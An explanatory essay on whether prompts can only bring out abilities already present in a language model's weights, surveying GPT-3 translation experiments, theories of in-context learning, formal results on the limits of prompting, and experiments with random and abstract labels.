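# Whether prompting can only surface capabilities already latent in model weights

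## What does it mean to say a prompt only brings out what the weights already hold?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and people then use it by supplying a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a few worked examples, and reading what the program adds. The wording of the prompt makes a large difference to the result. Many people who build and test these models explain this by saying that a good prompt brings out an ability the model already has, and that no prompt can give it an ability it lacks. If they are right, a tester who has searched hard for a prompt that works and found none has reasonable grounds to conclude that the model lacks the ability. If they are wrong, the failed search is weaker evidence, because someone else may write a prompt that supplies what the model is missing.

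*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a case that shows why the assumption is attractive. It uses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt is an instruction to translate French to English, then a colon, then a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". The most common failure is that the model adds another French sentence. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" makes a translation more likely, and putting the French sentence in quotation marks helps further. The most reliable prompt puts the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, so that almost any sensible continuation is a translation. The usual conclusion is that GPT-3 could already translate French and the first prompt failed to bring that ability out. This is hard to dispute, because the changes to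 the prompt contain too little information to teach a model French.

It is much less clear whether the same verdict applies every time a better prompt gets a better answer, and that depends on what "already has" means.

### The terms

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it computes a continuation from the text in front of it. GPT-3 has billions of them. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, but it does change the *context*, which is all the text the model can read at one moment, including instructions, examples, documents, its own earlier output, and results from tools such as a search engine. The *prompt* is the part of the context that someone supplies to get a certain behaviour. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model, whereas lengthening the prompt does not.

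*In-context learning* is when a model does a task better because of material in its context, with its weights unchanged. Usually the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. This is called a "few-shot" prompt, and a prompt with no examples is called "zero-shot". The name "in-context learning" is a little unfortunate, since researchers dispute how much learning happens. *Elicitation* is the work of finding the prompts, tools or training that make a model show the most it can do.

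Capability also differs from disposition. A *capability* is what a model can do under some stated conditions of prompting, tools and effort. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it almost identically, as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. A *disposition* is what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. GPT-3 had a disposition to continue in French under the bad prompt. A chatbot that refuses to write an insult also shows a disposition, and if it writes the insult when the request is reworded, it was capable of writing it.

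An ability is *latent* if it is present in the weights but does not show under ordinary prompting. One wrong answer is poor evidence that an ability is latent or missing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item as only an observation, because ambiguous wording, an unstable output or a mistake in reading off the answer could have caused the failure.

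### Where the assumption comes from

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described language models as "few-shot learners". Scores rose as more examples were added to the prompt, and with no examples the model often scored less than half of what it did with many. A common interpretation was that GPT-3 learned the task from the examples in the prompt.

Reynolds and McDonell proposed that the examples mostly serve to locate a task among those the model has already learned. Their argument had two steps. Translation requires the vocabulary and grammar of two languages, and a few sentence pairs contain almost none of either, so the knowledge has to come from the weights. And if the examples only indicate which task is wanted, a clear indication without examples should do about as well. They tried this on a standard set of French sentences, scoring the output with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference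 translations on which higher is better. These are the scores of a version of GPT-3 that they took to be the one with 13 billion weights:

| Prompt format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from OpenAI's paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| A sentence about a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not run | not run |

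The labels alone scored more than five points higher than ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding one example to the labels lowered the score, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story that the next sentence should continue. Ten examples only brought the score back to its level with none.

This is good evidence that examples can work by pointing the model to a task it can already do, but weaker evidence that they only ever work that way. On a smaller GPT-3, the labels alone scored 23.5, a little under the 25.1 that ten examples got in OpenAI's format. OpenAI had published a score of 38.3 with sixty-four examples on the larger model, higher than anything in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that test because of limits on their access. Their reruns of OpenAI's other prompts also scored below the published figures, for reasons they could not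 settle. They had the budget for only one task, translation, which strongly favors their thesis because nobody could fit a language into ten examples. When the whole rule fits in a line or two (label every animal "A" and every vegetable "B"), the first step of the argument does not apply. Reynolds and McDonell claimed only that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from its examples.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea of location a mathematical form. They suppose that every document in the training data comes about in two stages. First a hidden "concept" is drawn at random, say the pattern of short biographies, which run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Then the document follows that concept. A model that predicts the next word well has to work out, from the words so far, which concept lies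 behind the document at hand. A prompt that strings together "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" sets the same problem. The model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The second factor says how probable each concept is, given the prompt, and the examples do their work there. Compared with the right concept θ\*, a wrong concept θ enters the average with an extra factor of exp(n · r(θ)), where n is the number of examples and r(θ) is the average log-ratio of how well the two concepts fit the prompt. If r(θ) settles at a negative number, the factor shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate and only the right concept survives. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when each example carries more information about the concept than the prompt's odd construction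 destroys. (A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of examples is improbable text and confuses the inference a bit.)

The proof assumes that the right concept belongs to the family that produced the training documents. The theorem therefore shows that picking out a known concept is enough to produce in-context learning. It does not show that a prompt can do nothing else, because the proof's setup excludes other possibilities.

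Xie and colleagues also tested prompts from outside the family of training concepts. They generated a thousand artificial documents from five concepts, about ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained small models on them. The models improved with more and longer examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, and also when the training data held only one concept or random transitions between tokens. This supports the idea that a prompt locates a concept the model has already learned, though only in a very small setting. A model trained on five concepts has had little opportunity to learn a general method for handling a sixth, and it is an open question how much the result applies to a model trained on a large part of the internet. A Stanford AI Lab post on the theory acknowledges this difficulty, citing a demonstration in which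 GPT-3 almost perfectly followed an invented mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a "concept" might be a bundle of separately learned parts, such as a format, a meaning, and an operation like swapping, which a prompt could combine in new ways. That reconciles the theory with the demonstration, but it makes the set of available concepts much larger than the set of things the model has practised.

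### Three readings of "already in the weights"

The assumption can mean at least three different things, and people slide between them without much notice.

On the *fixed-function reading*, the claim means only that the model is a function of its input. A model with weights θ computes f_θ(x), a probability for each possible next token given the context x. The surrounding software picks a token, with some randomness, adds it to x and repeats. Since θ never changes during use, everything the model produces comes from applying the same f_θ to some context, and in that sense it was all in the weights. The claim is true on this reading, but it is equally true of a program that copies its input to its output. That program will print the plans of a submarine if someone types them in, even though its code contains nothing about submarines. So this reading puts no limit on what a prompt can get from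 a model, and it is no use to a safety tester.

On the more substantive *stock reading*, training leaves the model with a collection of finished skills (French translation, sorting film reviews into good and bad, sums up to a certain length), and a prompt selects one. Talk of locating tasks suggests this picture, which can be tested. If it is right, a good description should do about as well as many examples, and examples should stop helping once the task is clear. Wrong answers in the examples should do little damage as long as they still indicate the task, and no prompt should enable the model to do a task with no counterpart in training. The French scores bear on the first prediction and the five unseen concepts on the last. Experiments with scrambled and invented labels test the other two, and their results are mixed.

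On the *learner reading*, the weights also hold a general ability to learn from text, such as by following a newly written rule, inferring a pattern from examples, or working through a procedure in a manual. The context supplies some of the content, so what prompting can achieve depends on what people put into the context. Someone who holds this view can agree that prompting only brings out what is latent, because they count the ability to learn as latent.

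These readings differ widely when applied to the Python interpreter, a fixed program that carries out the steps written in Python code. Suppose someone gives it two hundred lines of code for a payroll system and it computes the month's wages. On the fixed-function reading, the interpreter already contained the payroll system, since nothing in the interpreter changed and the wages are simply what it computes on that input. But then it also contains every other program that anyone will ever write in Python, which leaves the word "contain" with little meaning. Most programmers would say that the interpreter supplied the ability to run programs and the two hundred lines supplied the payroll system.

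Python also comes with a library of ready-made functions. A one-line program that calls the sorting function works because somebody already wrote a sorting routine, so the program only brings out what was already there. Reynolds and McDonell, who called their method "prompt programming", thought of prompts in this way: a direct description of a task calls functions "which it assumes the language model has already learned". Real prompts presumably both call on existing abilities and add something new, as real programs do, and the amount of information in the prompt is a rough guide to how much each contributes. The labels "French:" and "English:" carry almost no information, so the French must come from the weights. A grammar and a dictionary of an obscure language carry a lot. If a model that never saw the language in training can translate it with the two books in its context, part of that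 ability comes from the books.

The comparison with an interpreter is imperfect. An interpreter with enough memory runs any correct program without error, whereas a language model misreads instructions, loses its place, and has a limited context length. The formal results on prompting address whether a fixed model could behave like an interpreter even in principle. An interpreter also contains no information about wages, while a large model's weights hold something about nearly every subject a prompt is likely to raise, so even a long prompt often supplements what is already there. But testers face the same problem with both. A complete inventory of an interpreter's library shows what short programs can do but leaves open what a long one can do.

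*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers one way to measure how much the context contributes. It tests multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, on tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones. Such a task might involve reading figures off a chart and then working out a percentage. The method scores the same step three times on the same weights: with nothing inserted, with the correct results of the earlier steps inserted, and with false results inserted. The probabilities of getting the step right in these conditions are called its "natural", "intrinsic" and "resilience" capability, respectively. "Intrinsic" is an odd name for the condition in which the model gets the most help. It makes sense if the aim is to separate one step from earlier mistakes, but a reader who saw only the name would not guess that the model had been given the correct earlier results.

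### Two definitions of capability

Since "capability" carries so much of the argument, it is worth seeing what exact definitions make of it. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) needed one for what they call the Master Key Hypothesis, the idea that capabilities correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, which researchers can extract from one model and add to another. Take a distribution Q of questions, a distribution P of prompts and a score m. The model M has the capability if

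E[ m(M; q, p) ] ≥ τ, averaging over q from Q and p from P,

where the average must also stay well above the baseline τ and survive small rewordings. They then divide capabilities into *latent* ones, which prompting or an intervention on the internal activity can bring out, and *absent* ones, which the model needs training to acquire.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH, a set of competition-style questions. The model solved 8.0% of them when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Adding a direction from a larger Qwen model raised this to 20.1% with no change to the weights. The fine-tuned version of the small model got 18.2% even with a step-by-step prompt. The researchers conclude that the ability was dormant and the added direction amplified it. That seems plausible, since one direction per layer is small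 compared with billions of weights, although the direction came from another model and is not a prompt.

With τ set at 30, purely for illustration, the definition gives different answers about whether GPT-3 can translate French, depending on which prompts in the table are counted, even though the weights and the French sentences stay the same. The three prompts in OpenAI's format average 23.6, so GPT-3 cannot translate French. The labels with no examples, the labels with ten, and the masterful translator prompt average 33.2, so it can. All seven prompts together average 28.3, so it cannot. Requiring robustness to small rewordings does not settle the matter, because going from OpenAI's format to the plain labels is a minor change of wording by Reynolds and McDonell's account, and it moves the score by more than fourteen points. The result therefore depends on both the model and P, which is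 chosen by whoever runs the test.

The division into latent and absent abilities has a further problem. It assumes the usual reading, in which a model can gain an absent ability only through training. A model that translates an unfamiliar language after reading a grammar book is hard to place in either category. It needed no further training, so on this reading the ability was not absent. But calling the ability latent implies that the language was somehow in the weights before anyone supplied the book.

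The other definition comes from philosophy, where since the early twentieth century some writers have held that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Applied to models, the definition is roughly that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the test questions whenever the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X. The background conditions are a way of prompting, a way of picking tokens, and a scaffold, meaning the software around the model. "Trying" is shorthand for that explanation and implies nothing about intentions. We can test for trying by looking at behaviour. If a model is asked for 17 times 6, its answer should change when the 17 changes, but not when "times" is replaced with "multiplied by". If the answers follow this pattern, multiplication explains them better than parroting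 or guessing does.

This definition handles the opening case. When GPT-3 wrote more French, it was not attempting a translation, so the failure does not count against its ability to translate French. Reynolds and McDonell had similarly suggested reporting benchmark scores with and without the "catastrophic" failures in which the model never attempts the task. They expected the gap between no examples and sixty-four to shrink or vanish without those failures, but did not run the comparison. The copying program is no longer a problem either, because copying best explains whatever it prints, including submarine plans. The definition also separates capability from disposition, whereas Balasubramanian and colleagues use "capability" and "behavior" interchangeably. Fine-tuning a model to refuse mostly affects how often it attempts a task, while asking it to reason step by step mostly makes its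 attempts more successful.

Defining a capability by the conditional "if the model tried to do X, it would succeed" has a problem when fine-tuning is so thorough that no prompt gets the model to attempt X. The conditional might still be true, yet most people would say the model can no longer do X. Philosophers face the same problem with human abilities and address it by also requiring that some course of action leading to X be practically open to the agent. For a model, that would mean having a real chance of producing outputs that lead to X.

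The conditional definition also works better than the average when the list of prompts changes. Adding bad prompts lowers an average, but under the conditional definition a longer list can only add abilities, because a single set of conditions is enough. The list still needs a limit, though. A prompt is one of the background conditions, so if a prompt may include a grammar and a dictionary, any model that can use them counts as able to translate the language, even before anyone writes the prompt. If the list excludes such prompts, the model counts as unable to. So the definition can't settle the choice between the stock reading and the learner reading, because its result depends on which one the tester had in mind when drawing up the list.

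"Cannot" is harder to establish under this definition because it means that no conditions on the list would work. A tester must also allow for luck, since a model that picked words at random would translate a sentence correctly once in an astronomical number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with luck by setting two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a problem within a computing budget. Below a vanishingly small ε, the problem counts as impossible for the model, and above a level δ, the model solves it reliably, with an unstable region in between. This is a sensible way to grade a problem as posed, but a reworded problem would need its own probability, and so would the same problem with a textbook chapter in front of it. A tester can measure some of these probabilities and has to guess at the rest.

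## Is there a limit in principle to what a prompt can make a fixed model do?

Several groups have proved theorems about this question. One group proved that a single network of finite size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Others proved that a prompt cannot change how a layer of a network divides its attention over the text that follows, or that some sets of tasks have no workable prompts of reasonable length. These results don't contradict one another, because they rest on different assumptions. The theorems differ in whether they concern a hand-designed network or any network, and whether they allow prompts made of arbitrary numbers or only text. The results also depend heavily on whether the model may write out its working before it answers.

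### A network that can run any program

All of these results concern *transformers*, the type of neural network behind almost every large language model. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved that a single transformer of fixed, finite size can compute every computable function on inputs of any length, given the right prompt for each function. A function is computable if some program can work it out given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call a system with this power *Turing-complete*, after Alan Turing's imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

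The proof constructs a model that acts as an interpreter. Qiu and colleagues first define a very small programming language whose programs work on two endless tapes of 0s and 1s, with a pointer over one cell of each. An instruction can move a pointer one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a given digit, or halt. They prove that these programs can compute anything a computer can, with little loss of speed.

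The prompt is the program, written in tokens. Most instructions take one token. A jump takes more because it has to specify a distance, and the fixed vocabulary of 23 tokens cannot include a separate token for every distance. The distance is therefore written as a row of plus or minus tokens.

The following program flips every digit of its input. Each input digit has a 1 in front of it so that the program can distinguish a digit 0 from blank tape.

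1. If the cell holds 0, jump to 9.
2. Move right.
3. If the cell holds 1, jump to 6.
4. Write 1.
5. If the cell holds 1, jump to 7.
6. Write 0.
7. Move right.
8. If the cell holds 1, jump to 1.
9. Halt.

The input 01 appears on the tape as 1011. The program changes this to 1110, which decodes to 10. The program is 35 tokens long in Qiu and colleagues' encoding, and it works on inputs of two digits or a million.

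The transformer runs the program by writing down each step in its *chain of thought*, the text a model produces on the way to its answer. This text is its only memory, so the transformer works out what the tapes hold from the moves and writes recorded there. The input is also encoded as the steps that would have written its digits onto the tape, and the transformer continues from there. When it reaches the halt instruction, it writes the output between two markers, and a simple routine extracts it.

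Qiu and colleagues rule out two trivial ways the theorem could be true. The transformer can't have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many and it has a finite number of weights. The prompt can't list the answers, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. The method therefore has to come from the prompt, and the weights supply the ability to carry it out. The amount of written working is also modest, at most on the order of t log t steps for a function that takes a computer t steps.

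The theorem assumes an idealised model with exact arithmetic, attention that puts all its weight on the best-scoring token, and as much written working as the program requires. It would fail without the written working. Earlier research had shown that transformers answering directly cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

The main limitation for language models is that Qiu and colleagues proved only that some transformer has this property, using weights they chose by hand. Not every transformer has it, since one whose weights make it print the same word forever will do so under any prompt. The proof also doesn't show that training on a large body of text produces weights of this sort. Qiu and colleagues describe their result as a theoretical underpinning for prompt engineering in practice, which seems too strong. The result shows that the transformer architecture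 doesn't prevent a prompt from supplying a wholly new procedure, but it doesn't establish whether a given trained model can follow one, or for how many steps before making a mistake.

### What a prompt cannot change inside a layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, started from the other end, with a model whose weights come from training. Their argument turns on the *attention pattern*. A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer every token draws information from the other tokens it can see. A list of shares that add up to one determines how much it draws from each. These shares, for all the tokens together, make up the attention pattern. If s(i, j) is the score that the layer's weights give to the pair of tokens i and j, then the share that token i gives to token j is

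A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, r)), summing over all the tokens r that i can see.

Putting a prompt in front of the text adds terms to the denominator of each attention share and leaves the numerator unchanged. If a token gives three words shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prompt then takes half of its attention, the shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prompt can reverse the order. If the prompt takes a share p, the layer's output is (1 − p) times the old output plus p times a term that depends on the prompt. Fine-tuning is different because it can change the attention scores themselves.

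Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small transformers. They used *prefix-tuning*, which places freely chosen numbers in front of the text at every layer and adjusts them until the model does as well as possible. A prefix can do anything a text prompt of the same length can, so if no prefix of a given length can make the model do a task, no text prompt of that length can either. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix couldn't make it start with the largest.

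One model was trained on four tasks at once: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. The training data didn't indicate which task was wanted, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a further experiment, a prefix got a model trained on these tasks to sort in ascending order and then add one, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% on a task that replaces each number with the count of times it appears (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). A light form of fine-tuning with exactly as many adjustable parameters reached 92% on that task, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the prefix's failure.

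This is the best formal support for the idea that a prompt selects skills the model already has, though it shows that a prompt can also combine them. It is much less clear how far the result extends to large models. The proof is exact for the layer where the prompt enters. In the next layer the inputs have changed, so the attention pattern can change too, and Petrov and colleagues show only that it changes in a more restricted way than fine-tuning allows. One version of their abstract calls these methods "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. The version revised in April 2024 replaces "strictly" with "potentially", which fits the proof better.

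The experiments also share a weakness with Xie and colleagues' tests. The training was too narrow to teach a general method for new tasks, so there was no way to explain descending order in a prefix to a model that only sorts in ascending order. Petrov and colleagues allow that a model with "algorithmic fundamentals" might do much more in context, and they leave open whether their results extend to large models. They also predict that in-context learning will probably fail at translation into a language the model has never seen, however many sentence pairs the prompt holds. This prediction doesn't follow from the theorem, but it can be tested.

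The result also doesn't conflict with the hand-built network, which uses the same few attention operations for every program to find the current instruction and then the relevant part of the record. A new program changes what these operations work on but doesn't require a new attention pattern. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, a follow-up by Petrov and colleagues, uses this to show that for suitable weights, a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. So a model that can't reorder its attention can still do something new in response to a prompt if its existing attention operations are general enough.

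Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach limits on prompting by a different route. Like Xie and colleagues, they treat a prompt as evidence about which of the hypotheses learned in training applies. Such evidence can only shift probability among hypotheses that already had some. They conclude that tasks outside the range these hypotheses cover require a change to the model's weights. How much this limits prompting depends on how broad that range is, and nobody has a list of what it includes for a large language model.

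### Prompts made of numbers

A network first turns each token into a list of numbers. A *soft prompt* supplies these numbers directly, so it isn't limited to the lists that correspond to actual tokens. Researchers find soft prompts by optimisation, and users can't type them. Some of the most striking theorems about prompting apply only to soft prompts.

Petrov and colleagues show the difference between ordinary and soft prompts with a simple count. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, and the prompt, question and answer are each one token long. There are V to the power V ways to assign answers to questions, but only V prompts. With three tokens in the vocabulary, that is 27 assignments and three prompts. A single soft token can specify any of the 27, if the network's designer arranges for the soft token to hold a table of answers written as fractions. A real number can have any number of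 decimal places, so in theory it can carry unlimited information.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that, with probability one, even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function when given a suitable soft prompt. The prompt works like a table of examples. Each soft token stands for a point where the function's value is known, and attention averages the stored values, giving more weight to points near the input. Statisticians have used this method, known as kernel regression, since the 1960s.

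A random network has no skills to select, so here the ability comes from the prompt, and the weights contribute only a general mechanism for averaging. However, the prompt may have to be very long. In the noisy case the error falls, up to logarithmic factors, as n to the power −2α/(2α + d), where n is the length of the prompt, α (at most 1) measures how smooth the function is, and d is the number of dimensions in which the question can vary. With α = 1 and d = 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes a prompt about 32 times as long. With d = 10, it takes a prompt a million times as long. The theorem also does not cover prompts made of words.

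Even soft prompts have limits in other settings. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under some assumptions about its pretrained weights, a single-layer transformer cannot memorise certain datasets through a soft prompt. In the difficult case, two example texts share a token, which ties the outputs for that token together in a way the prompt can't undo. Hsu and Lai avoid this problem because their question is a single point, with no surrounding text.

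### What goes wrong with text

Most people can prompt a model only with text. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what text alone can do, and its results are mostly negative.

The first of them is about finding prompts. Yu and colleagues prove that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether a good enough prompt exists for a given transformer and a list of questions with known answers, even if the list has only one question. Their result applies when the cap on prompt length grows as some power of the length of the answers. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but no known method always settles whether one exists without, in bad cases, an astronomical amount of searching. The proof builds a transformer and a task that encode a hard logic puzzle, so the result concerns the worst case. The prompts that people need for real models may be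 easy to find, as the French and English labels were for GPT-3. Still, there is probably no efficient general procedure for certifying that a model has no working prompt.

They then ask whether the right prompt can make a fixed transformer give any desired answers to a set of questions. That depends on how long the answers may be. If the questions and a maximum answer length are fixed in advance, one can design a transformer that has a prompt for every possible set of answers, provided that no question is the beginning of another. If the answers can be any length, there are sets of questions for which no such transformer exists. Longer answers require longer prompts, and as the prompt grows, the transformer's outputs for two different questions become more alike, until it cannot give them different answers.

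A calculation with the attention formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a token in the question scores 5 points higher than every token in the prompt. It gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1,000) of the attention, about 13%, when the prompt has 1,000 tokens, and about 0.15% when the prompt has 100,000. Fixed weights put an upper limit on the scores, so a long enough prompt always leaves the question with almost no attention.

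This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, whose transformer can compute any computable function. Yu and colleagues say in a remark that the settings are "quite different", because some of the earlier positive results use soft prompts and Qiu and colleagues' transformer was built specially to be Turing-complete. This is correct, but Yu and colleagues' negative theorem also covers specially built transformers, so the rest of the explanation lies in the definitions. Yu and colleagues use ordinary attention, in which every token gets some share. Qiu and colleagues use an idealised kind that gives everything to the highest-scoring token, so the token in the calculation above would get 100% of the attention however long the prompt was. Qiu and colleagues also let the transformer write pages of working before the answer and discard the working when they read the output, whereas Yu and colleagues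 score the probability that the model writes the answer straight after the question.

For the same reason, Yu and colleagues find that prompting works poorly when prompts are much shorter or much longer than the answers. When prompts grow more slowly than answers, a prompt may strongly affect the opening of a long answer, but the effect fades, and the average error over the whole answer hardly improves. When prompts are far longer than the answers, the model gives nearly the same response to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. If ten such questions need ten different answers, the model can do little better than give each right answer a one-in-ten chance. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answers can avoid both problems, but only in some transformers.

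Yu and colleagues conclude from this that prompt length should be kept in proportion to the answer. That advice seems to me the least well-supported part of the paper, since the theorems don't specify how long "far longer" is. The constants depend on the weights, so for a particular large model the trouble might begin at a thousand tokens or at a length that nobody will ever use.

### How much a prompt can carry

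The remaining limit doesn't depend on how transformers work. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats a prompt as a message about which task the user has in mind. If two tasks lead to the same message, the model gets the same input for both, so its output has to be a compromise between them.

Mguni and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports pain to a model on a ten-point scale. The true severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The ideal treatment intensity equals the severity plus random biological variation with standard deviation σ. Each point on the scale covers a tenth of the range, so severities of 0.61 and 0.69 are both reported as 7. A model given only "7" does best to aim for the middle, 0.65, and its squared error then averages 0.1²/12. Mguni and colleagues measure loss by how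 far the model's predicted distribution is from the ideal one, which here means dividing the average squared error by 2σ². The resulting loss is 1/(2400σ²), and no amount of data or training can reduce it.

This floor is about 0.04 if σ is 0.1 and about 1 if σ is 0.02. A perfect doctor who heard only "7" would face the same floor, so it comes from the report and not the model. If the patient could answer meaningfully on a hundred-point scale, the floor would be a hundred times smaller. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge this in their "fully revealing" case, where the prompt identifies the task exactly. This source of error then disappears, and any remaining error comes from limits in the model's ability to do the task.

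The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose there are K equally likely tasks, and using the same reading of the prompt for any two of them causes an average error of at least δ. If at most B bits of information about the task reach the part of the model that solves it, the average error across the tasks is at least δ × (1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K). With 1,024 tasks and 5 bits, this bound is 0.4δ. With 9 bits or more, the formula gives no positive bound, and one token of ordinary text can carry more than 9 bits.

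A prompt's length limits how much information it can give a fixed model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Suppose each of 10,000 items has a yes/no label decided by a coin toss. There are 2^10,000 possible labellings, so specifying one takes 10,000 bits. A prompt therefore needs at least about 10,000 / 16.6 ≈ 602 tokens to convey whichever labelling comes up. With fewer tokens, there are fewer prompts than labellings, and a fixed model that answers deterministically can produce only one labelling per prompt. This holds whatever the model's weights and however long it reasons.

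Allowing mistakes doesn't change the result much. If 90% accuracy is enough, each prompt covers every labelling that differs from the one it produces in at most 1,000 places, and the minimum prompt length falls to about 320 tokens.

The bound applies to arbitrary mappings, but few tasks people care about are arbitrary. Suppose the 10,000 items are the numbers from 1 to 10,000, and the label is "yes" for the primes. This is one of the 2 to the power 10,000 possible labellings, yet a prompt of a few words can specify it to a model that has learned what a prime is. A model that hasn't needs a one-sentence definition and the ability to apply it. Training can make the prompts for some labellings very short, but not for all of them, because there are fewer short prompts than labellings. The length of the shortest working prompt measures how much of the task the weights leave unspecified.

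The count is therefore not a tight limit on what a prompt can add. A dangerous procedure, a grammar or a set of rules for a game may fit in a few thousand tokens, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens can carry about 166,000 bits. The limit matters more when somebody uses a computer to search for a prompt that scores well on a list of test questions, because a long prompt may simply store the answers. Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt is long enough compared with the number of examples, there are transformers and tasks for which some prompt does well on those examples and fails on nearly everything else. A high score on 200 questions from an optimised prompt of 500 tokens is thus weak evidence of a general ability.

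### What the theorems imply for the three readings

All of the theorems hold the weights fixed, so they are compatible with the fixed-function reading, on which everything a model produces was already in its weights. On that reading, Qiu and colleagues' small network contains every program, as the Python interpreter does. Hsu and Lai's result is stranger still, since the same reading would put every smooth function inside a network with random weights.

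In principle, a prompt can do more than select one of a transformer's finished skills. The hand-built network cannot flip digits until a prompt provides the program, and a random network has no finished skills to select. Petrov and colleagues' experiments do support the usual view that prompts only select skills, at least for small models with narrow training, but even there a prefix could combine two skills into a task the model had never practised. Genewein and colleagues' Bayesian account also favours that view if the hypotheses a model holds are specific skills and not general methods.

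Qiu and colleagues prove that a transformer can fit the learner reading, on which the weights hold a general ability to use what the context supplies. Their network is an extreme case, since its only ability is to follow instructions. The results of Yu and colleagues and of Mguni and colleagues, together with the counting argument, limit this reading but do not refute it. Whatever the weights lack has to come from the context, which takes tokens, and the model has to keep track of the question while it reads. The NP-completeness result doesn't favour any of the three readings, since it concerns how hard a prompt is to find, not where the ability comes from.

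We cannot tell from these theorems which reading fits a large model produced by ordinary training. Its weights are neither random nor designed to run programs, and its training is far broader than four tasks on lists of digits.

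## Do examples in a prompt teach a task or only identify a known one?

The theorems cannot show how a large model trained on ordinary text uses its prompt, but a simple experiment can provide some evidence. The prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a seventeenth review with no label. If a prompt only selects a finished skill, as the standard view holds, wrong labels should do little harm. If the model works out from the examples which label goes with which kind of review, wrong labels should ruin its answers, and it should still do well when "0" and "1" replace the two words.

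In 2022, Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones hardly changed accuracy. This supported the idea, which Xie and colleagues had expressed mathematically, that examples only identify a task the model already knows. But most of the experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, and the result turned out to depend on model size.

### True, random and meaningless labels

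*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gave the two possibilities the names researchers still use. *Task recognition* means using examples to identify a task the model already knows from training. *Task learning* means using examples to learn a mapping from inputs to outputs that the model did not learn in training. If a model only recognises tasks, shuffling the labels among the examples would not change its predictions, because they depend on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt but not on how they are paired.

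An ordinary prompt allows both at once. Pan and colleagues therefore wrote each prompt in three versions:

- With *true labels*, the model can use recognition and learning together.
- With *random labels*, each example gets a label picked by chance from the usual set. The pairing now carries no information, so only recognition can help.
- With *abstract labels*, numbers, letters or symbols replace the words, and the prompt drops any wording that hints at the task. Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt, because they found that even "0" leans towards "negative".

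They ran these prompts on sixteen classification datasets, covering sentiment, toxic language, the topic or stance of a text, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. They tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, and two families of models from Meta, LLaMA (up to 65 billion) and OPT (up to 66 billion).

Task recognition, tested with random labels, improved little with larger models or more examples. Eight examples were enough to put the smallest GPT-3 about ten points above chance and the smallest OPT about five. Abstract labels tested task learning, which did improve with scale. Small models did badly however many examples they had, while the largest models kept improving with more examples. Given sixteen, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with these meaningless labels as with true ones. The largest LLaMA also improved but stayed below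 its true-label score.

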